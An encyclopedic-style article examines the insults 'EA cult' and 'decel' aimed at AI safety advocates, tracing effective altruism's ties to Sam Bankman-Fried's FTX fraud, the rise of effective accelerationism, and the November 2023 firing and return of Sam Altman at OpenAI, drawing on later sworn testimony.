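# "EA cult" and "EA decels": insults against AI safety after FTX and the OpenAI firing

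## Effective altruism, AI safety and the FTX collapse

"EA cult" and "EA decels" are insults that critics use against people worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Both link those people to effective altruism (EA), a charitable movement whose best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving 25 years for fraud. Calling the movement a cult implies that its members picked up the worry from one another. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist", someone who wants technology to slow down. Most of the targets work in or support AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including by slipping out of human control. Some are effective altruists, but many are not. The insults draw on the history of money and jobs that effective altruism and AI safety share.

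### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruists use evidence and arithmetic to try to work out how a given sum of money or a given career can do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Early followers chose malaria prevention after comparing charities by lives saved per dollar, and many also came to focus on factory farming because they counted the suffering of animals. Much of the evidence came from outside the movement. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, points out that development economists were running randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes years before the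 movement existed.

Effective altruists often choose between causes by asking how much good it would do to solve a problem, how far extra effort would go, and how little other people already spend on it. AI risk scored well because human extinction would be about as large a loss as anyone can imagine, and very few people were working to prevent it in the 2010s. The cause appealed most to "longtermists". Scribner (2026) explains in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that longtermists think protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority.

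The older causes did not go away. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement without directing it, concedes in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. But global health and development, he says, has for many years received much more money. (Robinson has an obvious interest in saying so.)

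Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* describes Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as the biggest funder of AI safety. Forlini reports that many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, believing that AI could do humanity enormous good and had a fair chance of destroying it.

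Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the closest ties to effective altruism, and the label fits its origins rather well. Its first funding round raised $124 million in May 2021. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Moskovitz as another, and describes both as well-known investors from effective altruist circles. Scribner cites an earlier finding by TIME that the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, but adds that neither Dario Amodei, its chief executive, nor his sister Daniela, its president, has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, is a leading figure in the movement and a former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic.

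It fits AI safety as a whole much less well. The worry is older than the movement. Obsolete mentions that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking shared it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit, turned to the risks of AI in 2005, four years before Giving What We Can was founded. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes how more people became involved after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In March 2023 more than a thousand people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee known for attacking social media, joined the cause with no earlier connection to it.

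Some of the people most alarmed about AI dislike effective altruism. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, faults the movement for growing too close to the AI companies and wants "humanists" to take over. Many people outside the movement also worry about AI. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

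### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a few pseudonymous Twitter users announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"). In December 2023 Forbes identified the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Another founder goes by "Bayeslord".

They want to develop AI as fast as possible and with little regulation. Verdon and the others base this on a theory they take from thermodynamics, which holds that life spreads by capturing and using ever more energy, that a civilisation should do the same, and that AI as capable as a human being is the best tool for doing so. They consider the risk of extinction negligible. If the risk proved real, they would trust many competing AI systems in an open market to contain it better than any regulator could.

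The name "e/acc" is a jab at effective altruism, which was a natural target. E/acc's founders thought fear of the future had taken over the technology industry, and effective altruists were the insiders with the most developed argument for being afraid. The founders used "decels" for everyone with that outlook, including cautious employees of large technology companies who had never thought much about AI risk. Investors soon took up the cause. The New Atlantis lists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, among e/acc's sympathisers.

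The founders' position is more nuanced than the slogans suggest. Bayeslord has said that they value work on making AI reliable and don't want to stop it, but that they oppose letting fear guide policy and the power that frightened people might give governments. E/acc began criticizing effective altruism six months before FTX collapsed, while Bankman-Fried was still a celebrity. The scandal gave accelerationists new grounds to attack a movement they already opposed.

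### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Bankman-Fried was involved in effective altruism before he made his fortune. TIME's 2023 investigation *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that he met MacAskill in 2013, as a student at MIT, and that MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the earnings away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". In 2017 he started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Donors from the movement provided the first capital, including a $110 million cryptocurrency loan from Tallinn, and nearly all the early employees were effective altruists. FTX, an exchange where customers could buy and store cryptocurrency, followed in 2019, and investors valued it at $32 billion at its peak.

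Bankman-Fried told FTX's customers that their deposits were safe and separate from the company's own money. But he had associates alter the exchange's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts, according to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. He spent the money on investments, real estate, political donations and repaying Alameda's lenders.

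In November 2022 the trade publication CoinDesk published a balance sheet that seemed to show Alameda relied heavily on a token FTX had created, and FTX and Alameda collapsed within the month (Fortune, 2024). The sentencing judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

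A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in November 2023, about two weeks before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. The trial judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the judge should have admitted evidence that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually get their money back. The appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026. In an opinion quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges held that customers were defrauded the moment their money went to Alameda, however strongly he believed that he might return it.

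The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable arm, gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months of 2022. About $33 million of that went to organisations with links to MacAskill. TIME does not say how much went to AI safety.

Bankman-Fried invested a far larger sum in Anthropic in 2021. The $500 million was around three times everything the fund gave away and four times what Anthropic's first round had raised. It bought about 13.6% of the company by Huxiu's figures, a share that had shrunk to around 8% by 2024. FTX's bankruptcy estate then sold the whole stake. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* lists the main buyers in the first and larger sale, led by a fund with ties to the government of Abu Dhabi. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) reports that the estate collected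 about $1.3 billion. That was roughly $800 million more than Bankman-Fried had paid, and the proceeds went towards FTX's debts. The later gains belong to the buyers, who include Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried began his career, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*.

Bankman-Fried was Anthropic's largest early investor but has had no stake in it since 2024. Critics tend to mention the investment without saying that it ended. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) describes as a supposed network of effective altruist billionaires with Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz among its backers. By then Bankman-Fried was more than a year and a half into his sentence, and the movement's money had long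 come from elsewhere. *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay in Compact, puts the 2025 spending of six grantmakers aligned with the movement at $1.25 billion.

### The argument from FTX to AI safety

Critics rarely spell the argument out, but it runs like this:

1. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist.
2. Effective altruists fund and staff AI safety.
3. So AI safety deserves distrust.

*Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) comes close to stating all of it, and calls the organisations that promote AI safety a "clan". A White House memo also mentions Bankman-Fried. The association came up again on 19 November 2026, when Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about FTX, on the same day that Anthropic's shares began trading. Scharpf based a column on the coincidence.

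The first premise is true. Bankman-Fried had sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2022 MacAskill was still describing himself as "remarkably aligned" with him. After the collapse, MacAskill said that Bankman-Fried had not embodied the movement's morals, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*, which may be true. The second premise is true of a large part of AI safety, but Strom overstates it by applying it to "just about everybody" in the field. Bengio and Harris are counterexamples.

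Even if both premises are true, distrust of one man doesn't by itself justify distrust of a whole field. Critics link the man to the field in two quite different ways.

The weaker version of the criticism is wrong to treat the fraud as refuting the claim that AI is dangerous. Whether people will be able to control a very capable AI system depends on how such systems behave and how well anyone can test them, and the answer would be the same if FTX had been an honest business. The same reasoning would discredit malaria nets, which the effective altruism movement also funds. The worry about AI also predates Bankman-Fried's money, since he was barely a teenager when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took it up.

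The critics have a point. Most people cannot check technical claims about AI themselves and have to rely on others, so it is reasonable for them to ask who is making those claims and who funds them. But a person who distrusts effective altruists for that reason can ask someone else, and many researchers outside the movement are also worried about AI.

The stronger version concerns judgement and rests on TIME's reporting. In April 2018 four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers, and said he would lie for his own gain. They offered to buy him out, but he refused, and the four resigned along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, another philosopher in the movement, around that time and in the months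 after, according to four people who knew of the conversations. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, recalls MacAskill treating the matter as one person's word against another's.

Bankman-Fried left the Centre's board in 2019. Yet Beckstead later ran the FTX Future Fund, and when Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" The argument is that if the movement's leaders could misjudge a man after warnings like these, there is little reason to trust their judgement about something as hard as the future of AI.

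The usual defence is that nobody could have known about the fraud. None of the people who gave the warnings say that they reported specific crimes, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after the walkout. A former Alameda employee writes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that those who quit before FTX existed had no first-hand knowledge of its dealings with Alameda, although they did know things about Bankman-Fried himself. Professional investors such as Sequoia Capital and SoftBank also put money into FTX. The people who raised the alarm in 2018 were effective altruists themselves, which fits poorly with the picture of the movement as a cult protecting its benefactor.

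This is a poor answer to a charge of bad judgement, though it would be a good answer to a charge of complicity, which TIME does not make. The warnings were about dishonesty, careless accounts and contempt for financial controls, the traits that ruined FTX. They were reason enough not to vouch for Bankman-Fried, even for someone who could not foresee an $8 billion theft. On the available evidence, the criticism of MacAskill and Beckstead holds, though TIME relied heavily on anonymous sources, and their side is largely missing because they declined to answer its detailed questions while an independent investigation was under way.

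The main link to AI safety is Karnofsky, who helped run the field's largest funder and now works at one of the leading AI companies. Anyone asked to rely on his opinion of a person or a partner has some reason to want a second one. But misjudging a rich friend's honesty is little reason to think someone has misread the evidence on how AI systems behave, and it is no reason to doubt researchers who never dealt with Bankman-Fried.

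Obsolete's criticism of the movement is more useful than either version. It argues that effective altruists put too much faith in heroic individuals and too little in institutions that can survive a bad one, and FTX had almost no safeguards against its founder. That complaint is fair, and it is also a reason to want outside checks on the people who run AI companies. The signatories of the March 2023 letter had already asked for such checks in the form of audits, certification and regulation.

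## "Decel" and the attacks on OpenAI's board in November 2023

### What "decel" means

By the autumn of 2023, "decel" had spread beyond e/acc. The economist Noah Smith explained the term on his blog, Noahpinion, in the first week of October, about six weeks before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. *Don't be a decel* widens the usual meaning considerably. Smith writes that most decels wouldn't describe themselves that way, but that their attitudes and beliefs "end up working in that direction".

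Smith devotes only one paragraph to AI. His main examples of decels are opponents of Covid vaccines and of solar power, and he calls the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s "perhaps the most successful decel movement of modern times". He dismisses the fear of extinction as limited to a few people online, and thinks most people who dislike AI are afraid for their jobs. One commenter objected that many computer scientists and engineers share the fear of extinction. The commenter agreed with Smith about most technology but thought AI was different, which is a common position in AI safety that "decel" describes badly.

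*New words*, a Cambridge Dictionary blog post from July 2024, defines a decel more narrowly, as a person who wants to slow down AI and other new technologies out of a belief that such fast progress will probably do serious harm. Smith's definition is based on people's effect rather than their beliefs and aims, so it includes someone who fights solar farms because they spoil the view, while Cambridge's does not.

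The dictionary's sample passage comes from a TechCrunch article of 20 November 2023, the Monday after the firing. The article neutrally counts Elon Musk and other signatories of that year's open letter as decels, and adds that decels are "still in favor of building new AI tech" but want to be more careful. The passage shows that a journalist was explaining the word to general readers that week, but one passage can't show how fast it was spreading.

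Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* suggests that "decel" is also a play on "incel", a word for men who are celibate against their will and often bitter about it. This is a guess, but it would explain why "decel" sounds much more contemptuous than "decelerationist".

A "doomer" thinks AI may well destroy humanity, while a "decel" wants people to develop it more slowly, though people often use the two words interchangeably. An illustrator who wants to slow AI down to protect her income is a decel, whatever she thinks about extinction. A researcher can also be a doomer without being a decel, for example by expecting a catastrophe but thinking a slowdown would only give the lead to a less careful company.

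Some press coverage of the firing treated belief in AI's dangers as if it implied support for regulation. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* describes doomers as people who think unchecked AI is an existential risk "and hence advocate stricter regulations", and contrasts them with "boomers", who play down the danger. But a person can believe in the risk and still think regulation would fail. And some regulations, such as a requirement that companies report accidents, might hardly slow development.

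### The firing, day by day

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement gave no examples and did not cite safety as a reason. Four directors remained: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University think tank. They governed a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, in which the independent directors held no shares.

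GeekWire later reconstructed the crisis from more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in a lawsuit that Musk brought against OpenAI and Microsoft.

| Date (2023) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | The board told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that it was about to remove Altman and wanted her as interim chief executive. |
| Friday 17 November | The board fired Altman at noon Pacific time and took the chairmanship from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who quit within hours. Microsoft, the largest investor, heard 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. |
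| Saturday 18 November | Microsoft drew up papers for a new subsidiary that could support Altman. |
| Sunday 19 November | Talks on Altman's return failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft said it was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. |
| Monday 20 November | A letter threatening mass resignations unless the board stepped down circulated among OpenAI's 770 employees, and 745 signed. Sutskever was one of them, and he apologised for his part in the firing. |
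| Tuesday 21 November | OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board made up of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. |

Altman was back in charge on Wednesday 22 November. The board had said almost nothing in public about why it fired him, so other people offered their own explanations.

### Armstrong, Khosla and Solana

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was one of the first to attack the board. By Monday morning he had written on X that if Altman's firing was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value" and investors would sue. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) quotes these remarks. Blockchain Tipsheet's *Coinbase CEO Armstrong On OpenAI Drama; FDIC's Gruenberg Under Pressure* has a longer text, in which Armstrong urges every talented employee to quit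 and join whatever Altman starts next. This time, he says, they should skip the "woke non-profit board", "eject the decels/EAs" and leave the founders in control.

Armstrong opens with an "if", but within a few sentences he tells people whom to throw out. He also treats three groups as one: effective altruists who buy malaria nets, engineers who test AI models for dangerous faults, and campaigners who want to halt AI training. People in these groups may never have met, and only the campaigners are clearly decels in the dictionary's sense.

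Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote an op-ed for The Information before Altman was reinstated. He argued that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its "misapplication" could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He didn't call anyone a decel, and the word "misapplication" leaves open the possibility that a more sensible effective altruist would have kept Altman.

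Khosla argues more broadly that founders should run their own companies, because the benefits of good founders "far outweigh the risks of bad ones". Armstrong drew much the same conclusion. Both men had an interest in this view, since Khosla's firm had invested in OpenAI and Armstrong runs a company he co-founded. It was also an odd time to argue for it, because Bankman-Fried, who had run a company he co-founded, was convicted that same month.

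The most elaborate attack came from Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires. In *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, written around Thanksgiving, he blames "a handful of decel cult members" for taking over the nonprofit and trying to cripple the company to save the world from an AI demon. The piece opens with a parody of an anti-racist slogan, "it is not enough to be non-decel, we must be anti-decel".

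Along with the jokes, Solana makes an argument about the directors' motives. Directors of ordinary companies usually stand to gain when the company does well, so even bad ones want it to prosper. OpenAI's independent directors had no shares, so Solana infers that they must have wanted something else. He decides it was status among effective altruists and "Rationalists", an overlapping online community that prizes careful reasoning and has worried about AI for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among the people with the most status there, and Solana reads his posts about the firing as a sign that he influenced the board.

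This argument is weak. OpenAI wanted independent directors with no financial motive, and advertised that they held no equity, because their job was to put the nonprofit's mission first. Solana offers no evidence that any of them wanted Yudkowsky's approval. He can't decide whether Sutskever was a believer or a dupe. He also calls D'Angelo "arguably sane" and describes his conflict of interest as commercial, since D'Angelo had founded Quora, which had a product that competed with OpenAI's. Yet D'Angelo was one of the four directors who fired Altman.

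Solana also quotes an explanation that didn't involve a cult. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and attributed it to a "breakdown in communication". Solana responds with a joke about Altman being bad at texting. Lightcap was not on the board and may not have known its reasons, but he was much closer to the events than Solana.

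Solana's claims about the directors' connections are better supported. Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and McCauley sat on the UK board of Effective Ventures, a charity tied to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Accounts differ on how many directors were effective altruists. Roberts counted at least two with ties to the movement. Semafor wrote that effective altruists held three of the board's six seats before the firing, in an article that Obsolete quotes and disputes. Solana wrote that a "decel cult" controlled or heavily influenced almost all the directors.

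By this point "decel" meant something very different from Smith's definition. Solana describes the decels as a small, insular group with a faith and a hierarchy. A person belongs by sharing the group's beliefs, even if they have never slowed anything down.

Near the end, Solana criticizes his own side. Silicon Valley had settled on a single opinion almost at once, and he had shared it. Hardly anyone was asking who had designed OpenAI's strange structure, or what would happen to competition and free speech if Microsoft ended up controlling such a powerful technology. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he writes. He still thinks Microsoft would "probably" have been a better owner than the "Rationalists", but he finishes by asking why everyone was cheering. This is the best part of the essay, because if a group's sudden unanimity is a reason to distrust it, the people denouncing the board deserved some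 distrust too.

### From "if" to a war of ideas

Other critics joined in that week. *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, from the free-market think tank CEI, suggested that the real story might be the board's worries about AI safety, which it traced to effective altruism's "outsized influence" in Silicon Valley. That Wednesday, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, criticised effective altruists for "self righteousness" in a letter to his staff, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Two days later in the Wall Street Journal, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) described a movement that had divided employees and executives at several AI companies, and presented the trouble at OpenAI as evidence of its influence. OpenAI's leaders had feared this kind of coverage, and two days before the firing they were discussing how to stop the press from portraying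 the company as a bunch of effective altruists.

Several early accounts were tentative. Armstrong qualified his with an "if", and Roberts, who compared Altman's firing with the collapse of FTX a year earlier, admitted it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed.

By December, press coverage was becoming less hedged. The Free Press presented the struggle as a fight for the soul of Silicon Valley between effective altruists and e/acc. It called Altman the "poster boy" for e/acc, while noting that he didn't use the label. An anonymous source told The Free Press that almost all the employees who had threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset".

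That last claim is hard to believe without more evidence. The firing had put at risk a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and many employees had been promised equity. They could have signed the letter out of loyalty, out of anger at the board's silence or for the money, without holding any view on accelerationism. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that effective altruism and effective accelerationism each give only "a thin philosophical veneer" to the technology industry's usual impulses.

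### The campaign for Altman's return

Private messages from that week give this last view some support. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman early on Saturday that he had an idea. By evening, Microsoft's lawyers had the papers for the new subsidiary ready to file. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the equity they would lose. Nadella later testified that the worst outcome would have been for all of them to leave and "go to our competition".

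Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but Altman consulted it about who should have one. When he asked about one candidate on the Tuesday, Nadella answered "No". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave another a "strong no", then a "Strong strong no". Altman wrote of the final arrangement that "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether Microsoft could accept it.

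The messages GeekWire quotes from those days are about lawyers, jobs and board seats, and none mentions effective altruism. The exhibits are a partial record, chosen to support Musk's case, and the participants may have discussed the directors' beliefs elsewhere. Still, Microsoft had enough reasons to want Altman back without needing a theory of why the board had fired him.

Lapowsky reports in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* that Chris Lehane, a political consultant who had defended Bill Clinton's White House during its scandals, also advised Altman during the crisis. She writes that Lehane joined OpenAI in early 2024 and was running its global policy work by that August. She does not say whether he promoted the idea that effective altruists had staged a coup.

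The coup claim would have suited Lehane's methods. In a talk at Amherst College, he recommended telling the public that the people behind an attack "have their own motives", and making sure that attackers face consequences. The coup claim similarly moves attention from Altman's candour to the directors' beliefs. But this resemblance doesn't show who started the claim, and Armstrong and Khosla had their own motives. "Coup" was also a loaded word, because OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director without warning. Yet the word remained in use, and even Lapowsky refers to "the attempted coup" in an article largely critical of Lehane.

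### Who counts as a decel?

"Decel" most clearly describes people who want a pause. The signatories of the March 2023 letter were asking for deceleration by any definition, but only of one technology, which many of them wanted eventually. The Truthdig essay, which is hostile to both camps, explains that many longtermists are cautious because they hope advanced AI will bring utopia and fear that a badly designed system would ruin the chance of it. Smith's comparison with people who reject vaccines does not fit them.

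Safety researchers who help to build frontier models, the most capable ones, are harder to classify. E/acc's founders would have called many of them decels for their caution, but their work seems to speed up AI, since a company can sell a model more widely once it is reliable. Solana concedes that effective altruists helped in OpenAI's early years, saying there was "never any building OpenAI" without their support. Williams, by contrast, attacks some of the same people as too close to the industry.

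Altman himself is even harder to classify. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to set up a licensing system for companies that develop large language models, a position he has since abandoned. By December he was the accelerationists' hero. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Altman agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that Musk replied "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counts all four of the biggest AI laboratories as endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also called for a slower pace that month.

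If they meant it, the men running the leading laboratories are decels by Cambridge's definition. An accelerationist might reply that they didn't, and that large companies favor rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Antonio García Martínez, a technology founder sympathetic to e/acc, had already told The Free Press in 2023 that big firms used AI safety to "keep a lot of start-up upstarts from competing". This is a serious objection to letting the largest companies write the rules, but it is a different accusation, because self-interest is enough to explain why a company would protect its market, without any appeal to effective altruism. Four days after the proposal, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a split in the industry over whether to coordinate a slowdown.

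In November 2026, Amodei announced in a sequel to his essay that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The delay was a small, deliberate deceleration by a company that still intends to train the model. Because "decel" can describe both this delay and a permanent ban, the label is a poor guide to what someone will do next.

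404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applies the insult to Trump, whom many accelerationists had supported. The article begins with Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, which called for faster technological progress and less regulation, and mocks effective accelerationists for hurting their own cause. The headline fits only Smith's definition, under which a president can be a decel if his policies hold technology back, whatever he intended. Cambridge's definition would also require Trump to think that technology is advancing too fast and to want to slow it down.

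## Whether effective altruists fired Altman to stop OpenAI

Brian Armstrong was guessing when he wrote of an "EA, decel, AI safety coup". *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, an opinion piece published in The Daily Beast the same week, argues for the same explanation. It links every director who voted against Altman to effective altruism, rules out misconduct as the reason for the firing, and concludes that a "tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI".

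The claim that effective altruists fired Altman to stop OpenAI is true only if they controlled the board's vote and used it to slow AI down. Solana and others go further and say the directors were willing to wreck the company. Hardly anyone outside the boardroom could check these claims in 2023, but Sutskever, Toner, McCauley, Murati and Altman have since testified about the firing under oath in Musk's lawsuit.

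### Who controlled the vote

Removing a member of the six-person board took a majority, or four votes. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote for their own removal, so all four of the others had to agree.

Toner and McCauley both have strong ties to effective altruism. Toner used to head Effective Altruism Melbourne, according to DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023), and she has spoken at the movement's conferences. She also worked at Open Philanthropy while its yearly grants grew from $10 million to more than $200 million. She took over Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, which he had obtained when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. McCauley's ties come through her seat on the board of Effective Ventures.

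There is little evidence that D'Angelo was an effective altruist. He had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Obsolete asked several long-time effective altruists about him, and none thought he was one. His name had never appeared on the movement's main online forum, where Toner's appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24.

Sutskever feared advanced AI. The Daily Beast's author recounts that Sutskever commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI and burned it. But many people who aren't effective altruists share that fear. Sutskever, D'Angelo and Altman himself all signed a May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

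Sutskever also had little to do with the two effective altruists. Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers questioned him on 1 October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that he had rarely dealt with Toner and McCauley in 2023 before he raised his concerns about Altman. He had only "vague knowledge" that Toner had ever been associated with Open Philanthropy, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board.

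Shortly before the firing, an OpenAI spokesman told the technology site VentureBeat that "None of our board members are effective altruists". The Daily Beast article and Obsolete disagree about almost everything else, but both reject this statement because of Toner's and McCauley's connections to the movement. Effective altruism has no membership list, so the spokesman may have meant only that neither director used the label, but the statement was still misleading.

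Effective altruists therefore cast two of the four votes. The firing needed their votes, but it also needed those of D'Angelo and Sutskever, who seem to have done more to set it in motion. According to CBS News, Toner testified that one starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide his worries about Altman. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He thought D'Angelo was most likely the director who asked him to put his evidence together.

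### Why they fired him

Sutskever put the evidence in a 52-page memo and sent it to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he didn't send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

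Most of the episodes the lawyers asked about concern management. In one, Altman told Sutskever and another senior researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, wanted to take charge of all its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands, and thought he should have refused them outright. This would be a strange grievance for an agent of effective altruism, given that Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic.

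The memo is weaker as proof that Altman lied. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever rarely checked her stories with the other people in them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the process that led to the firing was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. These failings are stronger evidence against the board's competence than against its stated motive, because directors can sincerely believe evidence that they have checked badly.

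Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. His testimony about Altman's dishonesty is more credible because it went against his financial interest. Those same ties to OpenAI are a reason to be more cautious about his unflattering recollections of Toner.

Murati supported the central complaint at the trial in May 2026. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), and that he had sometimes deceived her. Yet she had publicly supported his return in 2023, according to The Verge (2026). Evidently a person could think Altman dishonest and still want him in charge, which may explain why so many employees signed the letter demanding his return.

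Toner's explanation has changed little. Soon after the firing, she said it was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. She gave more detail in a May 2024 podcast interview, covered by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that all four could no longer believe what Altman told them. At the trial, she described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause".

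McCauley gave the jury much the same account. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that senior leaders had also raised concerns. She said that after the firing, directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup". If this second-hand account is right, the word "coup" was used inside the company as well as on social media.

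The only formal investigation reached a similar conclusion about motive. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023, and its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the decision arose from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, or about "the pace of development". They also concluded that the old board's public statement, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, accurately described its reasons.

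Outside readers cannot check the summary against the full report, which OpenAI never published (OODA Loop, 2024). The special committee that commissioned the report answered to a board that came in when Altman returned, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to assure customers that safety was not the problem. But the company gained nothing by confirming that its old board had accurately described its reasons for firing Altman, or by having its new chair, Bret Taylor, say that the directors had acted in good faith.

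WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. The summary contains no finding on whether he had lied.

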